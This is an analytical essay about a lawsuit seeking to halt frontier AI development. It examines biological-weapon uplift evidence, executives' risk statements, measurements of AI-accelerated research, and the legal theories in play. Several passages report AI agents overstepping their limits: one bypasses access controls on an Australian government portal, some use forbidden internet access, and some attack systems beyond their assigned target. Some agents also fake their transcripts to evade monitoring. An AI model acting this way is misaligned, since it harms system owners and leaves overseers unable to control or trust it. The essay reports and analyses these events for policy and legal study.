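In paragraph 8 the plaintiffs say that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of a large-scale biological attack. They cite a Reuters story about a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. They mention this warning just after his estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go very badly, but he gave that estimate two years after the hearing. Placing the two together doesn't show that he was giving odds for a biological attack.

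Amodei told the senators that the AI of the time could supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from that, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years (about July 2025 to July 2026) AI would be able to supply all of them, which would let many more people carry out large-scale attacks.

He was largely right about knowledge. By early 2025, a model was outperforming most virologists on questions about their own work. In June 2026, just inside his deadline, Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model. That decision only weakly confirms his prediction, because his own company made it, partly as a precaution.

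The evidence doesn't show that AI can supply every missing step. Hong and colleagues ran their trial at the start of his period and found no significant benefit for the full set of tasks. Three months after the period ended, the best model still failed most of the complete plans in *BenchBench-Cloning*. The best models of mid-2026 might have helped beginners a lot in the laboratory, but nobody seems to have checked.

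No large-scale biological attack using AI has come to light either. This doesn't refute Amodei, because he was predicting an ability rather than an attack, and because such attacks were extremely rare even before AI. His warning was a reasonable forecast that came true in part. Citing it in 2026 as evidence about current models would be a mistake, because much better evidence now exists.

### What specialists disagree about

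Biosecurity specialists disagree most about how much protection a lack of laboratory experience provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, call relying on it a weak security strategy. They and their co-authors, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. If they are right, most of the protection comes from controls on materials and from how few people want to attempt it.

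Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports them, since more than half of the beginners grew cells even without AI, far more than the researchers had expected. But only nine of the 153 completed all the core tasks in eight weeks. An attacker would have more time, but would also have to find a laboratory.

Quite a few other scientists consider existing measures sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese edition of a September story. That view is easier to defend if the people trying to build a weapon are beginners than if they are trained scientists with government backing.

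The forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* take a middle position. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably expect other obstacles, such as materials and motive, to offset much of the effect, though a doubled chance of an outbreak would still be terrible. Their forecasts became much more similar after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, so at least some of the disagreement comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more trials.

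### DNA screening and other defences

Many biology projects depend on companies that make DNA to order. These companies can check whether an order matches DNA from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. This screening is valuable because it applies when a plan requires physical materials, regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer has used.

*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's reading of the five cases, points to gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would get past screening, so screening companies have to keep improving as the models do. Legislators could close some of these gaps without deciding how capable an AI model should be allowed to be.

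ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter. On that view, DNA screening and chatbot filters would do little to stop the kind of state-supported research described in Anthropic's threat report.

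A freeze on the five defendants would have the same gaps here as for hacking. Current models would stay on sale, including those that Anthropic and OpenAI already treat as potentially useful to novices, and DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro tied with Beam on the virology test, could keep developing new ones. But the freeze would stop Anthropic from building a model that clearly passes the CB-2 threshold, which the company thinks its models are already close to in a few areas. The plaintiffs have a better argument for limiting future models here than they do with cyberattacks, because Anthropic believes its current models mostly cannot replace the world's few leading experts, which is the kind of help that worries it most.

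## The companies' own warnings and the prospect of self-improving AI

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs rely on the defendants' own statements to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. In paragraph 2, they write that the companies "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every person on Earth. They add that, by the companies' account, AI will soon start improving itself without human help and become impossible to control.

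The quotations in paragraphs 7 to 11 show that the people who run these companies have taken the danger seriously, in some cases for more than a decade. They don't show that the companies put high odds on human extinction. Only one contains a figure, and it isn't an estimate of the probability of extinction.

### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made both of the 2015 statements before OpenAI existed, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator. He told a technology conference that June that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," and added that in the meantime there would be great companies. The plaintiffs quote both parts of the remark but write that he "announced" it, which makes a dark joke sound like a formal forecast.

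The joke did reflect a real belief. In a blog post that February, Altman had called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The plaintiffs quote this accurately but leave out his next point, that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He was ranking dangers by how much harm they could do, and he gave no probabilities. His argument was also theoretical, since nothing like today's agents existed at the time.

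The plaintiffs are less faithful to the 2016 quotation. They write that Altman "prep[s] for survival" because of the risk that AI will attack us, but they omit two other fears he gave in the New Yorker profile they cite. He first mentioned a lethal synthetic virus, then named hostile AI and a nuclear war over scarce resources as other popular scenarios.

OpenAI's more recent statements would have served the plaintiffs better than Altman's remarks, because they are the company's policy on the technology it is now building rather than one man's opinions from before it had a product. OpenAI has said that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them robustly.

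Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014. He was referring to stories in which a man is sure he can control the demon but is wrong. The plaintiffs keep that meaning, but Musk offered no evidence or probability to support the metaphor. He also called for some regulatory oversight, which the plaintiffs could have usefully quoted.

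Musk warned of "civilization destruction" in a 2023 interview with Fox News, as ABC News also reports. He said that AI had this potential "however small one may regard that probability", though he considered the probability non-trivial. The plaintiffs keep the word "potential" but omit the comment on probability, the part most relevant to their claim about "intolerably high odds". Musk may have been entirely sincere, but he was also starting his own AI company that year, and later developed the technology he had warned about, so he had a commercial reason to want OpenAI to slow down.

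### Google DeepMind's paper

For Google, the plaintiffs quote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by researchers at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, but cite only a Fortune article about it. The paper describes it as plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030, though the date is uncertain. It is referring to a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a higher bar than the plaintiffs' definition of artificial general intelligence.

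The phrase "permanently destroy humanity" comes from a passage about what counts as severe harm. The passage gives risks of that kind as a clear example at the extreme end of a spectrum and leaves it to society to decide where severe harm begins. It doesn't predict that AI would destroy humanity or estimate how likely that is. The plaintiffs fairly describe it when they write only that AI "could cause" such harms, but readers may easily take this for a forecast because the paragraph follows talk of terrifying odds.

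Most of the paper is about prevention. It proposes ways to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, to train models to behave as intended, and to limit the damage if the training fails. In paragraph 5, the plaintiffs allege that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. The paper's plan may be unrealistic, and the authors acknowledge many unsolved problems, but a reader who saw only the quotation from the paper wouldn't know that it came from a plan.

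### Zuckerberg on superintelligence

The plaintiffs change the emphasis most in paragraph 11. They write that Mark Zuckerberg has acknowledged "many important concerns", from misuse in hacking and biology to keeping humanity in control of superintelligence. The quotation comes from Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026.

His list is longer than the plaintiffs'. It begins with job losses and the effects of data centres on local communities, and their ellipsis omits government tyranny and the need for democratic countries to lead. He also wrote that these were concerns "we are focused on addressing". Together, the cuts turn a broad list of policy problems into a list of catastrophes, though none of them makes the quotation false.

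The essay as a whole argues against the lawsuit. Zuckerberg is surprised that so much talk among AI developers is "filled with doom". He thinks that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign rivals race ahead. He believes the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone, so that people and institutions can check one another, and he made a similar argument to Mike Allen in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

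Platformer objects that this redefines safety as a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. The criticism is fair. Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people come to trust AI agents, developers will by definition have aligned them with people's interests. But people can trust an untrustworthy product, especially if its worst failures are rare.

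The plaintiffs also missed the passage that would have helped them most. Zuckerberg writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any company that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement will "inherently fall behind". He imagines such a system getting 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity and coming to outweigh everyone else combined. He also says that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is by definition pursuing its own goals. He proposes that several companies reach self-improvement at about the same time, while people direct most of the world's computing power. He is describing a race that he thinks no company can safely leave, which is much closer to what the plaintiffs fear than anything in paragraph 11.

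### What Amodei's 25% means

The only quotation that includes a number comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. The plaintiffs report this correctly. ABC News notes that he also saw a 75% chance that AI's future would go well.

AI could cause a catastrophe without killing everyone. It might help a dictator take permanent control of a country, make a devastating war more likely, or help someone start an epidemic that kills millions. In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, including misuse by people, organisations and states as well as failures of the models themselves. Extinction is only one of those outcomes, so his estimate for it must be lower. If he thought it made up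 one in five of them, for example, the 25% figure would imply a 5% chance of extinction. He hasn't said what the proportion is.

Amodei also did not calculate the figure from data, since there are no past cases to draw on. He gave no time frame, and the figure covers AI from every developer, so it doesn't measure the danger of Anthropic's next model or how much a freeze on five companies would reduce the total risk. Even so, it is remarkable that a chief executive believes the risk from his own industry is that high.

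One of Amodei's employees has given an estimate that matches the claim in paragraph 2 more closely than Amodei's does, because it is explicitly about extinction, though it is just as subjective. In September 2026, after another researcher had resigned in protest, an Anthropic researcher put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI identifies him as Evan Hubinger, who leads some of the company's alignment research. The plaintiffs don't quote him in their opening paragraphs.

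### The insurance passage

On 10 November, two days before the plaintiffs sued, Anthropic amended its S-1, the registration statement an American company files before it sells shares to the public. The plaintiffs write that, according to Anthropic, the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so great that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite it. They quote only the phrase "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident", and the part about the insurance industry is their paraphrase.

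Even in their paraphrase, the passage is about how large a loss could be, not how likely it is. Insurers struggle with any event that could cause enormous losses to many customers at once and has no history to base a price on. Ordinary US home insurance excludes nuclear accidents, for instance, but that doesn't mean an accident is likely.

Companies also list remote risks in share-sale documents to avoid lawsuits. American law requires them to disclose important risks that could cost investors money, and shareholders may sue if a company leaves one out and its share price falls. Listing too many risks does a company little harm, so its lawyers include almost everything they can think of. The company still has to believe what it writes, so the passage is good evidence that Anthropic considers such an incident possible.

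Risk factors are a poor format for this subject. The State of AI points out that they exist to warn investors about financial losses, and that extinction is "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". It expected Anthropic to translate the danger into more familiar business language. A sentence about insurance does roughly that, by presenting a catastrophe as an uninsured loss.

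In a more revealing passage of the registration statement, Anthropic had told investors by 6 November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Outsiders can check this statement, unlike a warning about uninsurable harm, because it concerns the near future and something that Anthropic measures.

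### What independent experts believe

In paragraph 3, the plaintiffs write that "science and independent experts in the field" support the companies' warnings, but they name no expert and cite no study there. Many independent experts share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton has since estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within about 30 years.

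*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, found more moderate but still serious concern among 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any advance in AI, and 10% for the same outcomes caused specifically by a loss of human control. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the answers depended partly on wording. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to reply. More than half of the respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

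Successful forecasters have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. The two groups argued for months and hardly changed each other's minds. The lower figure deserves some weight, but the same forecasters badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and the tournament took place before ChatGPT was released.

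Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of AI as a rival species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that useful AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control with ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for this view because several developers failed to apply such measures to their own tests. They also partly support it, since better versions of the same measures would have prevented most of the damage.

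The plaintiffs are therefore right that independent experts support the warnings, in that a large share of the field thinks a catastrophe is possible and worth preventing. But there is no consensus that it is likely. Researchers cannot currently establish the odds, because no experiment has measured them and experts' estimates range from under 1% to well over 10%.

### The argument for a runaway process

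Much of the disagreement turns on whether AI will start to build its own successors. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI, like many AI companies, has been pursuing recursive self-improvement, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of the dangers and hopes for a slowdown. The argument for a runaway process has five steps:

1. Models take over part of the work of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
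2. Researchers therefore improve the models faster.
3. The better models take over more of the work, so the next improvement arrives sooner.
4. Eventually models do all of the research, including deciding what to try, and people no longer limit its speed.
5. Models soon become so much more capable than people that nobody can understand or correct them.

The first step has already happened. The second is a matter of measurement, and the third depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

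For example, suppose that making a model's software twice as good takes four times as much research as the previous doubling did. A model that is twice as good might do twice as much research, so the next doubling would take twice as long and progress would slow down. If each doubling instead takes only 1.4 times as much research as the last, the next one takes about 70% as long and progress speeds up. Better models contribute more research in both cases, but whether progress accelerates depends on how much more research each doubling takes than the last, which nobody knows with much confidence.

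Limited computing power also slows progress. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and faster thinking doesn't create more chips. Cotra, who works at METR, has estimated how much this matters. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the methods that get more out of this power. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Other reasonable assumptions give a somewhat lower figure, so Cotra uses a range of two to three.

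Better methods come from both researchers' labour and experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal importance, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Allowing for the easiest ideas being found first, Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten to double overall progress today. She notes that staff at Anthropic informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

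Cotra finds this alarming because a tenfold increase in labour is an enormous change to have come so quickly. But the calculation also shows how strongly other constraints limit progress, since ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. The estimate is very uncertain, as Cotra says, and its agreement with the staff's reports is only weak evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) warned in its review of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

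Human work is the third brake. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks that are hardest for AI will take up a growing share of researchers' time and limit progress. For example, if AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster. People could remove this brake by letting AI decide which results to trust and which models to train, but they would be choosing to give up control, perhaps because a competitor had done so first.

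### What OpenAI and Google have measured

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In paragraph 2, the plaintiffs describe a moment when AI "will begin improving itself without human intervention", but OpenAI says its automated researcher will work under human supervision. The plaintiffs present the outcome they fear as the companies' plan.

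In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, on work done in October. Researchers gave agents many tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed 46% of them unaided, up from 23% in March.

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October |
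| OpenAI | Success at monitoring training runs | 79% |
| OpenAI | Success at writing code that serves models to users | 25% |
| Google | Growth of its internal index of AI capability | Steady, with no significant speed-up |
| Google | Code changes that a person still had to steer or contribute to | About 88% |
| Anthropic | Rate of improvement since October 2025, estimated by METR | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

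The agents' completion rate doubled in seven months, which is impressive, but they still needed help with, or failed at, more than half of these tasks. A research project consists of many tasks that depend on one another. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each of five tasks would complete all five only about 2% of the time without help or second attempts. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

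The rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If they give agents only the tasks that suit them, 46% overstates what the agents could do across all research. If they hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, the increase since March understates the improvement.

OpenAI's figures on use are even more striking, but they measure effort, so they are weaker evidence of progress. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every day of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, which rose to $2,400 by October. OpenAI warns that its overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, and it found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful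 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Google found in October that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, although it wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to contradict this. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is much weaker than AI that builds them alone. Both statements could be true, because AI may be sustaining progress that would otherwise have slowed as new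 ideas became harder to find. The October measurement is the better evidence, though, because the later remark has no data to support it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's figures to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. It compares the length of the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside these companies with the length that forecasters derive from benchmarks. The forecasters' estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A large gap is believable because benchmarks contain tidy tasks with clear answers, while real research is full of vague goals and missing information. The gap casts doubt on claims about how soon AI will do all of the research, but it doesn't show that research hasn't sped up.

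### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best evidence for a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out a week before the lawsuit. The plaintiffs don't cite it in their opening paragraphs. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

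Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. METR's central estimate was that progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. That might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

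The finding covers well-specified tasks, an important limit that some news summaries left out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, says simply that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, rightly questions how far the result applies to more complex real-world work.

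METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. The feedback argument depends on this attribution, because progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. It is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep the information from rival developers. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models and could share its main conclusions freely, so the redactions are a reason for caution more than suspicion.

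Anthropic had been less forthcoming in August. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and in it Anthropic acknowledged that the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is below two, but few readers would have guessed from Anthropic's public wording how close it was.

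The difference matters because Anthropic has a formal threshold at a twofold speed-up. According to Cotra, a company crosses it when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and she considers METR's report more important news about AI risk than the attack on Hugging Face. She writes that if the speed-up feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

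That extrapolation depends on the third step of the feedback argument, and METR has little evidence on it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), one of the people most worried by the report, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That his forecast proved too low is a reason to take faster scenarios seriously, but one year of doubled speed can't show whether the speed will double again next year or stay the same.

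The evidence covers only three of the five defendants, with no comparable measurement for Meta or SpaceX in these sources, and the findings differ. Anthropic's evidence shows a clear speed-up, OpenAI's shows agents doing far more of the work with an uncertain effect on progress, and Google found no significant change in October. Measurement may also get harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in the second half of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

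### From faster research to loss of control

Faster research brings more capable models sooner, but it doesn't by itself make them uncontrollable. People lose control only if a model also tends to act against their wishes, their safeguards fail to stop it, and they don't or can't shut it down. A company could double its research speed while keeping its safeguards working, and it could also lose control of a model it developed slowly.

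METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold for acceleration by then. Those two judgements would be hard to reconcile if the speed of research were enough to cause a loss of control.

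Speed makes control harder in a few ways. When a new model arrives in half the time, testers have half the time to study the last one, and some tests can't go any faster. The laboratory trial with beginners took eight weeks because the cells needed time to grow. Once agents do three times as much work as people, people can't read all of it and have to rely on other AI systems to monitor the agents. A model that helps to train its successor could also pass on a hidden fault or introduce one on purpose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control for similar reasons.

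The same agents can work on safety. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher will also be an automated alignment researcher, and AI agents have already found good ways to reduce known faults in models. Whether this is enough depends on how companies divide the work and on whether safety research is as easy to automate as other research. An agent running an experiment can immediately measure whether a model's score has gone up, but nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a model will behave well in a situation that has never arisen. OpenAI says that it can't assume safety will keep pace and that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

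For now, people can still stop the process. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that AI can't yet design its own successor without help, and it wants the world to have the option of a verifiable, global pause. Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September. However, the companies may not be willing to stop alone. If Zuckerberg is right that a company falls behind as soon as it holds back from AI self-improvement, each company will feel pressure to remove human review even if all of them would rather keep it. That pressure is a better argument for a rule that binds several developers at once than any of the quotations about the end of the world.

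The plaintiffs also want to stop the companies from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable systems. Such a rule would need careful wording. People still direct the research at OpenAI, but agents already conduct many of its tasks unaided, so a judge would have to decide whether a three-hour task counts as autonomous research. OpenAI's experience also shows how easily research can shift to models that a partial restriction doesn't cover. In August it tightened security for its Astra models, and the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% the following week. Researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity on other models.

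## What the allegations must establish in court

A judge could believe every incident in the complaint and still refuse to freeze AI development. The plaintiffs also have to show that the conduct broke a particular legal rule, that they are entitled to sue over it, and that the order they want fits the violation.

A defendant in a California court normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so the companies' first answers would be due in mid-December at the earliest. Until they file, their likely objections can only be inferred from the statutes and earlier rulings. Some lawyers already doubt that anyone can sue before disaster strikes, a view that Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* sums up in its headline as "Not So Fast".

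### How the Unfair Competition Law borrows other rules

Hetzscholdt writes that the plaintiffs rely on the "unlawful" and "unfair" parts of the Unfair Competition Law. A business practice is unlawful under this statute if it violates almost any other federal, state or local law. Lawyers call this "borrowing" the other law. A private plaintiff can sometimes borrow a law that only officials may enforce directly. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), for example, the California Supreme Court let customers sue over violations of a federal banking law after Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law.

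Borrowing doesn't make the other law any easier to prove. If the borrowed law requires knowledge, the plaintiffs have to prove knowledge.

"Unfair" is vaguer. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a dispute between competitors, the same court required unfairness to be tied to a policy declared by the legislature or to a threat to competition. Lower courts have since disagreed about which test to use in other kinds of cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, and others look for a policy in a specific law. The first test would suit the nonprofits better, though it would also let the companies count every benefit of AI in their favor.

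Three rules are the obvious ones to borrow or to use as a source of policy.

| Rule | What the plaintiffs would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance (Civil Code sections 3479 and 3480) | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of many people | Known incidents have harmed few people |
| Unauthorised computer access (Penal Code section 502, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | Someone knowingly or intentionally got into a computer, or caused access to it, without permission | Nobody at the company may have known |
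| Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Business and Professions Code section 22757.10 onwards) | A developer failed to publish, report or follow something the Act requires, or misled the public about catastrophic risk | The Act does not ban development |

Bot Mutiny lists five practices. The allegation about "systems that hack" has the clearest legal basis, because hacking is already a crime. The allegations about recursive self-improvement and the development of general intelligence have the weakest, because the frontier AI act forbids neither. For those two, the plaintiffs probably have to rely on nuisance or unfairness.

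### Nuisance without a neighbourhood

Public nuisance law was first used against problems such as blocked roads and foul-smelling workshops. California's definition is much broader, but the harm must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The Hugging Face attack was serious for one company and its customers. A court might accept that hundreds of similar intrusions together affect the public, so it matters a lot what the plaintiffs' uncounted "thousands" of events were.

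According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs point to past incidents and potential future harm. The future harm would easily affect enough people, but it has not happened. California courts can stop a nuisance before it begins, though they generally want to see that it is likely, not just possible.

The plaintiffs' most useful precedent may be *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeal court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. The case shows that a product can be a public nuisance and that a maker's knowledge of the danger counts heavily against it. But that case concerned paint that was already in houses and whose effects on children were known to doctors.

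A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different from the public's. The nonprofits may avoid this requirement by using nuisance as the basis for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The defendants could reply that this lets the nonprofits sue over the public's injury without having one of their own.

### The Australian database, step by step

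The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a good test of the hacking claim because OpenAI has apologised for it and few of the basic facts are disputed.

The agent that acted was OpenAI's and ran on a model the company was using internally, so there was no customer to share the blame. Section 502 applies to persons, which includes companies but not software. But it also covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed, a description that fits a company that starts an agent and connects it to the internet reasonably well.

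Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. So OpenAI couldn't escape liability to a victim merely by saying that the agent acted on its own.

The bar covers only harm to the plaintiff, and the nonprofits don't own the Medicare portal. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. If another statute requires knowledge, the plaintiffs must still prove it. They stress that the agents acted "without human control", but stronger proof of that makes it harder to show that a person at OpenAI knew what was happening.

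**Was the access unauthorised?** Anyone may visit the portal and download what the government publishes there. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court interpreted the federal hacking law by asking whether the gates to a particular part of a computer were up or down. Under that test, an agent that bypassed access controls to reach unpublished data lacked authorisation. OpenAI would have a much better argument if the data had been at an unlisted address that anyone could type in. The portal's logs could show how the agent reached the data.

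**Does the law require intent, and whose?** Section 502 requires the person to act "knowingly", and the federal law requires intentional access. Under California's Penal Code, someone acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts, even if they don't know the act is illegal. OpenAI doesn't appear to have been aware of this intrusion when it happened.

The plaintiffs could try to prove knowledge in two ways. First, they could point out that an OpenAI team had seen agents using forbidden internet access in late May, about three weeks earlier. That is good evidence of carelessness, which may matter in a nuisance claim, but it does not by itself show that OpenAI knew an agent was inside an Australian government system. Second, they could argue that OpenAI knew whatever the agent "knew", just as the law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. But the Civil Code's rules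 on agency are about people, and no settled California rule treats a model's reasoning as its developer's knowledge.

This gap narrows with each incident. OpenAI could plausibly say in June that it had not expected an agent looking up health costs to break into a government portal, but it no longer can. If it kept running similar agents with similar access, a judge might well infer that it knew what they would do.

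The known exposure was limited to aggregate statistics and internal file names. Section 502 lets a computer's owner recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, so Services Australia might have a claim even if the agent damaged nothing. The nonprofits have no such claim and would be using Services Australia's injury only to show that a practice is unlawful. They would still need an injury of their own.

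**California law probably reaches the conduct.** Section 502 treats a person who causes access to a computer in one jurisdiction from another as having accessed it in both. The reach of the Unfair Competition Law is less clear, because California courts presume that the state's statutes don't govern conduct outside the state, as its Supreme Court explained in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) puts OpenAI's principal place of business in San Francisco. If the staff who set up the agent worked there, the plaintiffs can argue that the wrongful conduct took place in California and only its effects were abroad.

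The case could easily fail because knowledge is hard to prove, even though the break-in is well documented. The Hugging Face incident presents a similar difficulty, because the agents attacked real systems but OpenAI had told them to attack only a specified target.

### A frontier AI law without a ban

California's frontier AI act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to assess catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The act also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

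It uses many of the same terms as this lawsuit. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

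The events of 2026 fall well below those figures. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack may better fit another category. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents developed a way to fake what their transcripts showed, although METR found only small trials of it. If that met the definition and OpenAI failed to report it in time, the plaintiffs could base their claim on a fairly conventional violation, but they don't allege one in the opening paragraphs.

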